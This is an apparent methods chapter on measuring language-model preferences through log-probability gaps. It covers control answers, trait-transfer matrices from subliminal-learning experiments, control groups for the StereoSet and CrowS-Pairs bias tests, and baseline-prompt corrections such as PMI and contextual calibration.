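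The researchers subtracted the summed log-probability of the shifted sentence from that of the usual one. They did this with twelve models, on nearly 400,000 sentences built from templates and about 700 taken from a corpus. Both orders contain the same words, so word frequency can't explain a difference.

They tested four kinds of shift:

- When a long object moved behind a phrase such as "at the park", the models' lead for the usual order shrank as the object grew relative to the other phrase, but levelled off above zero.
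- When two phrases such as "to the mall" and "with my sister" changed places, the gap went below zero, so the models came to favour the shifted order.
- The gap also went below zero for "sent her a gift" against "sent a gift to her".
- For "looked up her question" against "looked her question up", the gap fell at first and then partly recovered, which didn't fit the expected pattern.

The "gift" sentences don't match exactly because one version has an extra "to". An extra word should count against a version, but the models came to favour the version with "to", so the mismatch can't have produced the result. Two versions may also differ slightly in meaning. At the end of a long sentence, "at the park" could describe where the man sells water, while the shifted order makes it clear that the meeting was there.

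Tur and colleagues had 126 native English speakers compare 500 pairs to test whether the gaps matched human preferences. The correlation between a model's gaps and the human ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, depending on the model and the kind of shift, and was generally lower for instruction-tuned models than for their base versions. Near-perfect lexical matching gives a clean measure of the model's preference for one order, but people don't necessarily share that preference, and for particles like "up" they often didn't.

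Researchers studying other preferences could use the same method. "I prefer emerald to crimson" and "I prefer crimson to emerald" contain the same words, so most of the difference in frequency cancels. The remainder includes any habit of mentioning one of the colours first.

### Place in the category

An answer can be a category or a member of one. "Green" covers emerald, jade and olive, so it gets probability in every context where any green would do. The difference in probability between a shade and a basic colour includes this advantage, and matching the word frequencies won't fully remove it. It is fairer to compare two shades, or two whole families with the probabilities of all their members added together.

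Members of a category also differ in how typical they are. A robin comes to mind as a bird more readily than a penguin does. Some words also have a meaning outside the category. The colour words "emerald" and "orange", for example, also name a gemstone and a fruit. A good control is comparable to the target answer in both respects, so "ruby" might be a suitable control for "emerald" if the prompt could bring gemstones to mind.

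### Relatives of the target

For claims about training, the answer most like the target can be a poor control, because training that makes one answer more likely often makes similar answers more likely too. Zhao and Zhong measured how often this happens in subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a teacher's bias from data that doesn't mention it.

The experiments used 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, with each category divided into six groups, such as geographic regions or colour families. Each trait had its own teacher and student, which always started from the same model. The teachers' data was mostly sequences of two-digit numbers, but some experiments used random tokens, chemical symbols, solutions to maths problems or Python code. The experiments covered five models.

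Most studies check only whether the student comes to favour the teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong scored all 30 answers for every student, which gives a table of 30 by 30 that they call the trait-transfer matrix. The entry for a taught trait *z* and an answer *a* is the average, over ten questions *q*, of the log-probability gain:

G(z, a) = average of log [P_after(a | q) / P_before(a | q)]

The usual measure of subliminal learning is the diagonal of this table, where *a* equals *z*. The rest of the table shows what happened to the other answers.

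Emerald teachers raised "green" by more than they raised "emerald". Across 30 combinations of category, model and type of data, some other answer gained more than the taught one in 678 of 900 evaluations of a taught trait (75%). In 508 of the 900, an answer from the same group gained more than the taught one. The margin exceeded 1 nat in 418 of the 900.

Each taught trait had 29 competitors, so if teaching a trait did nothing special for it, it would come first in about 30 of the 900 evaluations. It came first in 222 and fell short in the other 75%. The students therefore picked up something specific to the trait, but usually not enough to put it ahead of every other answer. The evaluations reuse the same traits and models, so they are not 900 independent pieces of evidence.

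#### Separating shared from specific gains

Some answers rise whatever the teacher loves, and some teachers raise nearly every answer. To remove both effects, Zhao and Zhong double-centred the matrix. From each entry they subtracted the average for its teacher and the average for its answer, and then added back the average of the whole table:

centred G(z, a) = G(z, a) − teacher average − answer average + overall average

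Suppose an emerald teacher raises "green" by 3 nats (again with invented numbers). This teacher raises the 30 answers by 1 nat on average, all teachers raise "green" by 2 nats on average, and the overall average rise is 0.5 nats. The centred entry, which is the part of the rise specific to this teacher and this answer, is then 3 − 1 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5 nats.

Double-centring is the same as taking a difference of differences against every other answer and every other teacher and averaging the results, so it uses the whole table as a control. It also makes the starting model unnecessary, because an answer's log-probability before training is the same for all teachers, so subtracting the answer's average removes it.

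Even after centring removed the general shifts, answers in the taught trait's group, excluding the trait itself, gained more than answers in other groups. This was true in all 30 combinations, though the difference ranged from a trivial 0.03 nats to 5.84 nats.

#### The largest gain and the most probable answer

A gain in log-probability measures how much an answer rose, but not how probable it ended up. For example, compared with a control student, the student of a teacher that loved vermilion gained 10.9 nats on "red", 6.2 on "scarlet" and only 0.2 on "vermilion". Yet "scarlet" ended up the most probable of the thirty answers, with 82.9% of their combined probability, while "red" had 17.0% and "vermilion" had 0.0014%.

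Ranking the answers by gain and by final probability also gave different results for the scarlet teacher. "Red" gained slightly more than "scarlet" (11.4 nats against 11.0), but "scarlet" ended with 90.5% and "red" with 9.4%. The two rankings can differ because the answers start at different probabilities, and because of the averaging over questions. An average of logarithms gives a lot of weight to questions where the answer is very improbable, while an average of probabilities mostly reflects questions where it is likely.

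The taught traits did poorly by either measure. For one model trained on numbers, a competitor beat the taught trait in 64 of 90 cases by log gain and in 72 of 90 by final probability. But the rest of the matrix depended heavily on the measure. Outside the diagonal, the correlation between the two centred versions was only 0.26 for colours, 0.31 for animals and 0.46 for cities. A report should therefore use log gain to show which answers training made more likely and final probability to show what the model now answers.

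#### Close and distant controls

The running example has the same structure. Tuning raised emerald by 1.2 nats and green by 0.9, so emerald gained only 0.3 nats against green. Someone who used green as the only control might conclude that tuning barely affected emerald. Emerald gained 1.0 nat against crimson, so someone who used only crimson might conclude that the training data favoured emerald in particular, although green shared most of that gain.

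The combined probability of the two greens rose from 8.3% to 20.5%, while emerald's share of that total rose only from 1.1% to 1.5%. This is much stronger evidence for a shift towards green than for a shift towards emerald. Comparing the target with a close relative leaves out the part of an effect that they share, while comparing it with a distant control attributes the whole effect to the target, so a study of training needs at least one control of each kind.

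The most common answer is an especially risky choice of distant control. Early in Zhao and Zhong's training runs, after 43 of 471 steps, the log-probability of "blue" had fallen for 29 of the 30 colour teachers (all except yellow), while those of most other colours had risen broadly. If "blue" had been the only control, training would have seemed to increase the preference for almost any colour.

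### One control or several

When there is only one control, a gap could mean that the target is high or that the control is low. If emerald leads crimson by 0.5 nats, the model may just disfavor crimson. With ten matched shades as controls, one unusual shade has little effect on the result, and the spread of the ten gaps shows how much the result depends on the choice of control. The target's rank among the ten shades can also serve as a test.

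The gap between a target and several controls depends on how the controls are combined. In the tuned model, the average log-probability of blue, green and crimson is about −3.0, which puts emerald 2.8 nats behind. Their summed probability is 50.5%, or −0.7 nats, which puts emerald 5.1 nats behind. The sum depends almost entirely on the most common answers, while the average gives crimson as much weight as blue. Neither figure is very informative here because the three controls differ so much from each other. It is better to average only over controls that match the target, and to report close relatives and common answers separately.

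Having more controls also gives researchers more chances to pick a convenient one after seeing the results. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. It scored six Norwegian models on the same collection of tests in two ways. These differed in five choices, including the form of the questions and the correction for answer length, and each choice would have been easy to defend on its own. The two rankings were largely the reverse of each other, with a rank correlation of −0.6, where −1 is a complete reversal. The model that came first under one method came last under the other.

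Researchers should list the controls before scoring the tuned model, so that the result can't influence the choice. They can choose controls using word frequencies, token counts, meanings and the base model's probabilities, which are all available beforehand. The list should state the rule for including an answer, which controls are close relatives, whether the score is a sum or an average, and which comparison will decide the claim. The write-up can still include anything added later, as long as it is labelled as a later addition.

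Zhao and Zhong did much of this in a second experiment, in which each teacher loved two colours. Before training, they drew 50 pairs of colours that had similar effects on the model's internal activity and 50 pairs with opposed effects. They also fixed the list and named the main outcome, which was the average rank of the two taught colours when all thirty were ranked by gain. They trained on and reported every pair. The average rank differed only modestly, at 6.3 for similar pairs and 7.5 for opposed ones. They feature a larger difference, in the gap between the two colours' gains, which was 5.4 nats in opposed pairs and 3.0 in similar ones. They label that comparison exploratory, so a reader can tell which result they had committed to in advance.

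## Putting the same sentence to a control group

Even a carefully matched control answer differs from the target in ways nobody has measured. Researchers can estimate how much these differences affect a model's preference by putting both answers into the same sentence about a different group. If a model prefers "lazy" to "diligent" when the sentence is about women, and prefers it just as strongly when the sentence is about men, little of the preference is specific to women. Two widely used tests of social bias omitted this check. When other researchers added it to one of them, most of the measured bias disappeared.

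### How the two tests score a pair

Both tests date from 2020 and were designed mainly for masked language models, which fill in a blanked-out word using the text on either side of it. For *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), crowdworkers in the United States wrote sentences with a gap, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". They also supplied a stereotypical word for the gap ("soft"), an anti-stereotypical one ("determined") and an unrelated one ("fish"). The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotypical word a higher log-probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The group stays the same, and the anti-stereotypical word is the control.

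*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one of its 1,508 pairs, one sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other has "male" instead. Comparing the probabilities of the whole sentences would favour whichever group has the more common name, so Nangia and colleagues score only the words that the two sentences share. They hide these words one at a time, leave the group word visible, and add up the log-probabilities. They also point out that StereoSet's method lacks this protection, so a word can score higher simply because it is common.

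Both papers give 50% as the ideal score. Nadeem and colleagues offer two readings of it: the model has no preference in any pair, or it prefers stereotypes and anti-stereotypes equally often. These are very different models, because the second could hold strong stereotypes in half of the sentences. A model that picks words at random also gets 50%. To penalise that, Nadeem and colleagues multiply by the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful word to the unrelated one:

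combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 72, and a random model gets 50.

On CrowS-Pairs, the popular models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT scored 60.5%, 64.1% and 67.0%, and all three scored above 50% in each of the nine categories of bias. But 50% is the right baseline only if an unbiased model would find the two options equally probable on average. On StereoSet, for example, an unbiased model will score above 50% if crowdworkers tend to choose common words for stereotypes and rarer ones for their opposites.

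### The same sentences about other groups

Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, tested this by rewriting StereoSet's sentences. They swapped the genders in 250 of them, which turned the example above into "Boys tend to be more ___ than girls". They also made a filtered set of 147, because many of the sentences weren't really about gender. Those about grandmothers and schoolboys, for example, were often about age. For profession and race (which in StereoSet mostly means nationality), they replaced the group in each sentence with ten others drawn at random. Their colleagues also wrote 142 sets of sentences in Slovak, all on the stereotype that men are more competent than women.

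For each sentence, they calculated the gap between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words, first with the original group and then with the control group. The table gives these gaps in nats for RoBERTa-base and, in the last row, for SlovakBERT.

| Sentences | Mean gap, original group | Mean gap, control group | Correlation | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 39% |
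| Gender, filtered | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 35% |
| Race | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 43% |
| Profession | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 30% |
| Slovak gender | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 47% |

The models preferred the stereotypical words for the control groups too. The control groups scored between 58% and 78% on StereoSet's measure. With 50% as the baseline, that would mean the models also hold these stereotypes about randomly chosen nationalities and professions. The gaps for the two groups were correlated strongly enough that one predicted the other quite accurately, so the gap depended mostly on the sentence and its two words.

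A false positive is a sentence in which the model prefers the stereotypical word for the original group, but prefers it even more for the control group. If the group made no difference, a little under half of the sentences where the model prefers the stereotypical word would be false positives by chance. The Slovak rate of 47% is therefore about what we would expect if there were no effect, while the 30% rate for professions is low enough to be consistent with a real effect. The raw score was also wrong in the opposite direction. In 50% to 64% of the sentences it counted as anti-stereotypical, the model leaned even further towards the anti-stereotype for the control group.

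Word frequency explains part of the shared preference. Pikuliak and colleagues compared the gaps with the difference in the two words' log frequencies in Google Books and found correlations of 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession. Squaring these shows that frequency accounts for 8% to 17% of the variation between sentences. Matching the words for frequency would therefore have reduced the problem but left most of it.

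The other models tested gave broadly similar results. A large version of ALBERT averaged 0.45 nats for the original professions and 0.18 for the controls. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, came closest to the assumption behind StereoSet, with a mean of about zero for the race controls. The control groups consistently scored lower than the original groups, which suggests that some of the bias was real.

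### The same groups with the stereotype reversed

CrowS-Pairs already compares two groups, but it lacks a control pair of sentences to which the stereotype doesn't apply. A model might prefer "Men are always" to "Women are always" whatever comes next. Pikuliak and colleagues reversed the stereotype in some of the gender pairs. They negated the sentences in 66 pairs and replaced a key word in 65, changing "Women don't know how to drive" to "Women don't know how to cook", for example. A model that relies on the stereotype should lose its preference for the sentence about women, or reverse it.

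With negation, RoBERTa's mean preference fell only from 0.32 to 0.28 nats, and the scores before and after correlated at 0.87. With a new key word, the mean fell from 0.26 to 0.03 nats and the correlation was 0.76. The means are too imprecise to conclude much from, since their margins of error are 0.33 to 0.40 nats. The correlations are better evidence that something other than the stereotype drives the score.

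The negation result is ambiguous, however, because models of BERT's generation handled negation badly. Either the score doesn't depend on the stereotype, or the "not" had little effect and the model processed "Women aren't weak" much like "Women are weak". This kind of control needs a change that can be shown to affect how the model processes the sentence, and replacing the key word is safer than adding "not".

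### Subtracting twice

StereoSet compares two words for one group, and CrowS-Pairs compares two groups on one stereotype. Combining the two comparisons takes four sentences. The log-probabilities in this example are invented.

| Sentence | lazy | diligent | lazy minus diligent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "All women are ___" | −6.0 | −7.1 | 1.1 |
| "All men are ___" | −6.4 | −7.3 | 0.9 |
| Women minus men | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

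StereoSet's method uses only the top row, where "lazy" leads "diligent" by 1.1 nats, making it three times as probable. StereoSet therefore counts the sentence as evidence of bias against women. But "lazy" also leads by 0.9 nats for men, so only 0.2 nats depends on the group. This means the odds of "lazy" over "diligent" are about 22% higher for women than for men.

Comparing the columns first gives the same answer. "Lazy" is 0.4 nats more probable for women than for men, which looks like a stereotype. "Diligent" is also more probable for women, by 0.2 nats, perhaps because the model gives character traits in general more probability after "All women are". Subtracting this 0.2 from the 0.4 leaves 0.2 nats again.

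This works because one can write the log-probability of a word *w* in a sentence about a group *g* as three terms:

log P(w | g) = A(w) + B(g) + C(w, g)

*A* is the word's general advantage in this sentence, *B* is how probable words of this kind are after the group's name, and *C* is the association between this word and this group. Subtracting one word from the other removes *B*, and subtracting one group from the other removes *A*. The difference of differences contains only the associations:

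[C(lazy, women) − C(diligent, women)] − [C(lazy, men) − C(diligent, men)]

Pikuliak and colleagues propose this as a replacement for both tests. RoBERTa's mean was 0.22 nats for the filtered gender sentences (30% of the original gap), 0.10 for race (26%) and 0.25 for profession (44%). For the Slovak sentences, the mean was 0.035 with a margin of error of 0.04, so there is no clear evidence of bias.

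The second subtraction also makes the estimate more precise. For the filtered gender sentences, the original gap had a margin of error of 0.26 nats, but the difference of differences had one of only 0.08, because the quirks of each sentence cancel out. (The margins for race and profession are even smaller, but they appear to treat the ten rewrites of a sentence as independent. Widening them threefold to allow for this would still leave both results above zero.)

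The paper also reports the other order of subtraction for the unfiltered gender sentences. The stereotypical words were 0.086 nats more probable for the original gender than for the other one, and the anti-stereotypical words were 0.099 nats less probable. The difference is 0.185 nats, which agrees with the 0.18 from subtracting the words first.

The old and new scores often disagree about individual sentences. StereoSet's gap and the difference of differences had the same sign in only 51% to 62% of cases. Even when both scores indicate that a model is biased, they mostly identify different sentences as the evidence, which matters to anyone trying to locate the bias or train it away.

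### What the control group must be like

The result depends on the model's associations with both groups, so it can't be attributed to the target group alone. Suppose "lazy" has a general advantage of 0.7 nats in the example, and the model's stereotype of women adds 0.4. If the model has no stereotype of men, the difference of differences is 0.4. If it also has a weaker stereotype of men as lazy, which adds 0.2 nats, the result is 0.2, as in the table. If that stereotype adds 0.6 instead, the result is −0.2, and the model would seem to favour women even though it stereotypes them as lazy.

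A control group with the opposite stereotype inflates the result. This is a particular risk with gender, because many stereotypes about women imply the reverse about men. "Boys tend to be more soft than girls" contradicts the original sentence, so it isn't a neutral control. A model that associates softness with girls would give "soft" a higher score in the original sentence and a lower score in the control, so the same association would count twice.

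Randomly chosen control groups may share the stereotype being tested. Pikuliak and colleagues note that their program might replace Ethiopia with Sudan, to which the same stereotype may apply. They used ten replacements per sentence, which limits the effect of any one bad replacement, just as having several control answers does. Choosing groups with no particular reputation for the trait is better still.

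All four sentences also have to make sense. Pikuliak and colleagues had to drop four of StereoSet's gender sentences, some because no sensible swap existed. Even when the sentences make sense, small changes can matter. They noticed that results for Slovak sentences of the form "Women don't know how to X" often flipped when they put the verb in the past tense. The subtraction requires the word's general advantage to be the same for both groups, and these flips suggest that it isn't always, which is a reason to test several versions of each sentence.

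The result can also be misread in two other ways. First, neither subtraction removes associations that are true. One StereoSet item concerns Norway's cold climate, and replacing Norway with Brazil should change the gap a great deal, but only because the model knows some geography. Second, a result of zero means that the model treats the groups equally, not necessarily well, since a model that insulted men and women equally often would also score zero.

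### The tests since then

Researchers had already noticed a separate problem with the quality of the sentences. Pikuliak and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Su Lin Blodgett and others that found only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items admissible and put the share of problematic StereoSet items as high as 94%. One CrowS-Pairs example printed by Nangia and colleagues compares people "from the Middle East" with people "from the Canada", so a model could prefer the first sentence purely for its grammar. Nangia and colleagues now warn on the CrowS-Pairs code repository that it "may not be a good indicator" of social bias in language models. But better sentences would not have supplied the missing control. The filtered gender set gave much the same result as the unfiltered one, and the Slovak sentences, which Pikuliak and colleagues believe are more valid than the English ones, had the highest correlation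 of all.

Two tests of the same bias should at least rank models in a similar order. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) checked this for gender bias in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, using BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and versions of them trained to be less biased. They found a rank correlation of only 0.33 between the models' scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. It rose to 0.45 after they corrected or removed faulty sentences and made every pair differ only in gender. StereoSet's sentences were mostly about personality, while those in CrowS-Pairs were mostly about behaviour. Balancing the types of stereotype as well raised the correlation to 0.67, so some of the disagreement came from the tests covering different stereotypes. The higher correlation doesn't show that either score is valid, because two tests without a second control can agree when they share the same flaw.

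Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested how much the results depend on the wording of the question. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotypes, using five equivalent wordings such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" In 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs, the answer changed at least once.

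That figure needs a control too, because models sometimes change their answer even when the prompt is identical. On a subset of 320 combinations, answers changed in 10.5% of cases on average across three different wordings, and in 6.3% across three identical prompts. More than half of the instability would therefore have occurred without any rewording. The difference of about 4 points has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.5 if the 320 combinations are treated as the independent units, but the interval includes zero if the eight models are treated as the units instead.

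The format of the task made a larger difference. Gan and colleagues turned the 200 stereotypes into four kinds of question, modelled on the bias tests StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ and CLEAR-Bias. In nine of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, the model that chose stereotyped answers more often in one format chose them less often in another. GPT-5.4, for example, chose them 7 points less often than Llama-3 70B in the BBQ format but 24 points more often in the CrowS-Pairs format. In four of the nine pairs, the reversal was within the margin of error. Gan and colleagues also found serious faults in 17 of the 200 converted questions they reviewed, but all nine reversals remained when they left these out.

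One reason for the disagreement is that choosing a stereotyped answer can mean different things. In the CrowS-Pairs format, the model had to pick the more natural and plausible sentence, and it can recognise a stereotype as familiar without endorsing it. Gan and colleagues also had the models explain their choices. In 31.2% of responses across the four formats, the model chose the stereotyped option but gave an explanation that did not endorse the stereotype, as judged by a panel of three models. The reverse happened in only 3.0%.

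They could compute log-probabilities for two of the models, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama-3 70B. Both scored about 53% in the StereoSet format, but 48.5% and 43.5% in the CrowS-Pairs format. Someone who compared these scores with 50% would conclude that both models are slightly biased in one direction in the first format and in the opposite direction in the second, even though both formats used the same 200 stereotypes. With so few items, the margin of error is about 7 points, so none of the four scores is clearly different from 50%.

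The study also suggests a way to reduce error without collecting more responses. Gan and colleagues tested how closely 200 responses per model could reproduce the average over 360 prompt templates. Using one template for all 200 responses gave an average error of 10.6 points. Spreading the responses at random over the templates and statements reduced the error to 1.9 points. The average over many templates isn't necessarily the model's true bias, but a score from a single template may not be close to that average.

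Researchers still use the raw scores. *RobustDebias* (2026) says it uses StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs because they are popular, and *DebiasRAG* (2026) treats a score closer to 50 on either benchmark as less biased. But if a model would score 60% on the same StereoSet sentences about control groups, as RoBERTa roughly did, lowering its score to 50% for the original groups would count as an improvement even though it would make the model favour anti-stereotypes.

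Recent work with CrowS-Pairs also omits one of its original controls. Nangia and colleagues scored only the words that the two sentences share, but they knew of no practical way to do this for models that read from left to right, as most current ones do. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) and *MASCRDM* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for reducing bias during training, both compare the log-probabilities of complete sentences, so the frequency of the group's name affects the score again. Zhang and colleagues report that their system lowered the CrowS-Pairs score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 64.5% to 63.0% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.4% to 64.9%, against an ideal of 50%. Changes this small are hard to interpret when nobody knows what an unbiased model would score. During training, the same system uses a better-controlled measure, which scores only the shared ending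 of a sentence and compares each group's version with one that doesn't mention a group.

*WarBias* (2026), a bilingual test of stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people, builds the second subtraction into its main score. It takes each sentence's log-probability, subtracts the log-probability of the same sentence about a neutral group, and compares the results for the stereotype and the counter-stereotype. But the main score is still a percentage of wins, so a large lead counts the same as a negligible one.

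## Choosing the baseline prompt

Changing the prompt, like changing the group in a sentence, can show how much of a gap would appear anyway. The researcher scores the same two answers after a baseline prompt, which should lack the influence under study, and subtracts the gap between their scores from the gap after the test prompt. The result, another difference of differences, is the corrected gap. But every candidate baseline has effects of its own, and the corrected gap includes them with the sign reversed.

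In the running example, the tuned model gives emerald a log-probability 0.5 nats higher than crimson's after "My favourite colour is". The table adds two possible baselines, with all figures in nats.

| Prompt | emerald | crimson | Gap | Corrected gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "My favourite colour is" | −5.8 | −6.3 | +0.5 | |
| "The colour is" | −6.0 | −6.8 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| "N/A" | −7.5 | −7.4 | −0.1 | +0.6 |

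Whether emerald keeps its lead over crimson depends on the baseline. Asking for a favourite raises crimson by 0.5 nats and emerald by only 0.2 compared with "The colour is", which puts emerald behind. Compared with "N/A", it raises emerald by 1.7 nats and crimson by 1.1, which enlarges emerald's lead.

A corrected gap therefore shows which answer's probability the test prompt raises more, not which answer the model favours. Suppose the tuning taught the model to write "emerald" whenever a sentence calls for a colour. It would also do so after "The colour is", so subtracting that baseline would remove the suspected preference. "N/A" has the opposite weakness. It doesn't mention colours, so if "emerald" is the more common colour word, that advantage stays in the gap.

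The uncorrected +0.5 is the relevant figure for the claim that the model prefers emerald to crimson now, and a baseline only helps to estimate how much of that figure is due to wording. If the claim is that asking for a favourite makes the model more likely to say emerald in particular, "The colour is" is the better baseline, and the −0.3 counts against the claim.

These are the usual candidates.

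| Baseline | What subtracting it should remove | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty prompt | How common the answer is in any text | Erratic probabilities |
| "N/A" in place of the input | Leanings caused by the rest of the prompt | "N/A" may mean something in the task |
| Short topic-setting phrase | How common the answer is within the topic | The phrase may bring out the preference too |
| Random words | Leanings caused by the rest of the prompt | Accidental links with the rest of the prompt |
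| Average over real inputs | Whatever the inputs have in common | The inputs may favour one answer for good reason |
| Neutral system prompts | What the model would answer without the instruction | The prompts may not be neutral |
| Statement of indifference | A side preference that might interfere | The model may choose as if the statement weren't there |

### Surface form competition

The best-known correction comes from multiple-choice tests. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub",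 which isn't an option. GPT-3 also correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a short phrase that sets only the topic:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

For the prompt "The bar closed because", the topic-setting phrase is just "because". In an invented example, the question about the bath gives "cup" a probability of 0.4% and "whirlpool bath" 0.1%, while the topic-setting phrase gives them 0.2% and 0.001%. The question doubles the probability of "cup" but multiplies that of "whirlpool bath" by 100, so "whirlpool bath" scores 3.9 nats higher.

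The score is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable one thing becomes given another. Ordinary PMI would divide the answer's probability given the prompt by its probability with no prompt. Holtzman and colleagues found that the no-prompt estimates "vary wildly", because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to estimate the probability of isolated snippets and many of the answers are very rare on the web.

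Rescaling the probabilities of the listed options so that they add up to one can't replace a baseline. *PromptNCE* (2026), which estimates PMI by prompting alone, explains that rescaling would work only if all the options had similar baseline probabilities, and in practice these differ substantially.

The correction helped on most of the tests, but not all. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest GPT-3 model. In the "Baseline alone" column, the model picks the answer with the highest baseline probability without seeing the question.

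| Test | Uncorrected | Corrected | Baseline alone | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 58.0 | 10.6 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 66.7 | 16.3 | 20 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 89.2 | 56.0 | 50 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 53.5 | 43.5 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 63.3 | 36.2 | 25 |

On OpenBookQA, the answer with the highest baseline probability was usually wrong, so dividing by the baseline removed a source of error. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, choosing that answer did much better than chance, so the baseline contained information about the right answer, and dividing by it probably discarded some of it.

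The same risk applies to measuring preferences, where there is no answer key to reveal the error. Surface form competition also affects these measurements. A model that favours emerald may split its probability among "emerald", "emerald green" and "a deep emerald", while "crimson" has fewer alternative wordings. Dividing by a baseline probability corrects for this if the model splits its probability in about the same way after both prompts.

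### Content-free inputs

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) instead kept the prompt and replaced only the input with text that should carry no information. In one example, they showed GPT-3 a negative review and a positive one, each with its label, and then asked it to label "N/A". An unbiased model would give both labels equal probability, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

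Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input, then rescales the results to add up to one. On a logarithmic scale, the division is again a subtraction. For the input "N/A", the odds of "Positive" are 61.8 to 38.2, or 1.62, which is 0.48 nats on the logarithmic scale. If a real review gets 60% "Positive", its odds are 1.5. Dividing by 1.62 lowers them to 0.93, a probability of 48%, so the label changes to "Negative".

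The bias came partly from how common the label words are. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It also came from the examples in the prompt, since the model favoured labels that appeared often or near the end of the prompt. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The baseline therefore has to keep the examples in the same order, since a short phrase like "because" would miss the bias they cause.

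Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's predictions for "N/A", an empty string and a marker that stands for a hidden word. In their tests, calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

"N/A" is free of content in some tasks but not in others. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tried it on a task in which Google's PaLM 2 had to choose the label "entailment" if a sentence answered a question. With "N/A" in both slots, the question and the sentence were identical, and the model favoured "entailment", apparently because the texts matched. The correction then subtracted a bias that real inputs don't share.

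An earlier method replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts and averaged over 20 draws, but it also failed on this task. Zhou and colleagues suspect that random words can form accidental links with the examples in the prompt.

Their alternative is to average the model's scores for each label over a batch of real inputs, rather than artificial ones, and subtract that average. This worked better than the older methods on most of their tests, but it assumes that the labels should come out roughly even. If 80% of the reviews in a batch really are positive, the average correctly leans towards "Positive", and subtracting it makes the results worse. When measuring preferences, subtracting the average removes whatever the model favours across all the questions. A model that leaned towards emerald in fifty questions about colours would end up with a corrected gap of about zero.

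### How the corrections fare on newer models

All of this work used models that are now several generations old, but the formulas are still in use. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing language models, compared ways of scoring answers on 15 models. It prescribes the PMI correction for three tests, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, with the single word "Answer:" as the baseline. For other tests, it avoids the correction unless there is a strong reason to do the extra computation. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies the correction to the same three tests.

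A baseline prompt that is too short can miss a bias that depends on the prompt's layout. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), models choose from menus of three, four or six options. The researchers first used a neutral prompt without a menu, but later rejected it because a model's leaning among the option strings exists only when there is a menu and changes with the number of options. They now use the real menu with the content of every item removed. Even so, three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option in only 58.0% of cases in one comparison and 63.4% in another. The researchers use PMI as their main score because they committed to it in advance, whether or not it gives the best results. The section on answer order and response format covers corrections for favouring a particular option label.

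Researchers also have to choose how strongly to correct for the baseline. *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), which ranks medical diagnoses, multiplies the baseline term by an adjustable factor α. Setting α to 0 applies no correction, setting it to 1 subtracts the full baseline term, and setting it above 1 can penalise diagnoses that are common but correct. With "The colour is" as the baseline, emerald's corrected gap is 0.5 − 0.8α. The gap changes sign at α = 0.63, so a researcher who could choose α freely could report a gap in either direction.

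#### One baseline for each shortcut value

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of the older methods. A shortcut is a feature that a model relies on even though it has no bearing on the right answer. In one task, six open models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. The shortcut was a statement at the end of each input, in which the user said they thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect or were unsure. In the other task, the models judged from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. The test sets reversed the usual link between the shortcut and the right answer, so relying on the shortcut led to mistakes.

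The score below is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (such as a correct solution) ranks above a negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The models had no extra training.

| Correction | Maths solutions | Occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| One content-free baseline for all inputs | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| One average over real inputs | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| A content-free baseline for each shortcut value | 0.187 | 0.806 |
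| An average over real inputs for each shortcut value | 0.489 | 0.564 |
| Average over edited copies of the input | 0.609 | 0.792 |

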